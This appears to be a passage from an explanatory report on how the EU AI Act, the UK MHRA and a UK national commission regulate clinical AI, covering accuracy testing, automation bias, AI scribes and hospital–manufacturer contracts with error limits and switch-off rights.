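The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies two groups of systems as high-risk. These are listed uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and AI in products that need an outside body's approval, such as many medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and must state their accuracy in the instructions. They must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

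HTN reports that the UK's MHRA doesn't regulate scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Hospitals therefore have to find out for themselves how often a scribe invents a diagnosis or omits an allergy. Manufacturers of many other AI products self-declare them as Class I, the lowest risk class. The commission found that this leaves the risks and benefits poorly understood, and suggested that some of these products may need outside review before use.

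The commission also recommended continuous monitoring and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Its report is only advice. A cross-government response will follow separately (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026).

None of these US, EU or UK rules sets a general maximum error rate for clinical AI, so manufacturers and hospitals have to choose their own. Digital Health Insights observes that human clinicians face no strict limit on mistakes either. The UK commission wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to state who is responsible for which risk controls, so that front-line staff don't bear all the responsibility after installation. For the medication tool, the contract could include the limit of 1 in 10,000, require notice before any model change, and let the hospital switch the tool off without penalty when it meets a stopping rule.
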